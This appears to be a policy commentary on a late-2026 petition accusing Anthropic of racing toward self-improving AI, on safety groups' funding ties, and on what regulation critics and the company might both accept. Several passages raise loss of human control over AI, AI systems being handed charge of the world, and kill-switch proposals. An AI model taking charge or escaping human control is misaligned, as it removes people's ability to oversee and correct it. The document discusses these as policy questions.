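On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes much of it. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first, despite the company's own warnings that people might lose control of such systems or use them to gather too much power. It says the company has undercut its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to gather power "in the name of the greater good".

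At least 80 people had signed at launch, and more than 1,000 have signed since. Signatories include Max Tegmark, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Nate Soares of MIRI, the leaders of ControlAI, and the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow. Tegmark accused Anthropic's leaders of publicly warning about self-improving AI while privately boasting about it to investors. Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. The sale still raised more than $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

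The statement is more useful as a judgement on Anthropic's reputation than as a guide to policy. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to speed up, signed it alongside people who want it stopped. They can agree that Anthropic seeks too much power and still disagree about what governments should do. The statement includes no tests of Anthropic's models and no argument that any rival is safer.

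The Center for AI Safety also complains that safety groups rarely criticise Anthropic because they depend on its money. It exaggerates when it says Anthropic's leadership is "roughly" the sole funder of the field. Coefficient Giving has spent more than $530 million on AI risk, though its main donor, Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. The worry is more reasonable for the future, because Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, every 1 per cent of it that they own would yield $12 billion for charity, over 20 times what Coefficient Giving has spent on AI risk. Small research groups hoping for some of that money would find it hard to criticise Anthropic publicly.

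By December, people were also arguing about Anthropic's ultimate aims. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* describes a dispute over whether AI companies intend to let their systems take charge of the world once the systems seem wise enough. Anthropic's Jan Leike denied wanting that. Mowshowitz thinks most AI company leaders dislike the idea but have no better plan for what to do with a superintelligence. He thinks the only good alternative is not to build one.

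### What both sides could ask of governments

Anthropic wants governments to make it legal to coordinate the pace of AI development and to negotiate with other countries, and it prefers one federal standard to many state ones. Tegmark and Soares want a prohibition. ControlAI has proposed British legislation to ban superintelligence and an amendment to create a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety wants rules on the development process. Alexander wants governments to negotiate a pause, but would not advise the United States to stop alone while China continued.

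On 12 November the Alliance for Secure AI and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, arguing that the companies neither understand nor control what they build. The suit treats Anthropic like the other four companies and quotes leading figures at all five on the dangers of AI.

Yet most people on either side could vote for the same short bill. It might require embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised, and protect employees who follow Coxon's example. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, wants companies to tell the government how much of their AI research they have automated. These reports would help a regulator pace development and help supporters of a ban know when it is urgent. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, adds tighter controls on chip exports, because they would strengthen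 the American position in treaty talks. He also says that four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want to keep safety rules even if they slow AI down.

The quarrel matters when legislators have to decide who can stop a model and whether states may pass stricter rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to the pro-regulation group Public First Action in 2026, and its approval of a bill reassures legislators who fear harming the industry. Before the leaked draft, many safety groups might also have taken Anthropic's approval as a good sign. Groups that signed the MisAnthropic Statement will now check any federal bill Anthropic supports for a clause overriding the laws of California, New York and Illinois.
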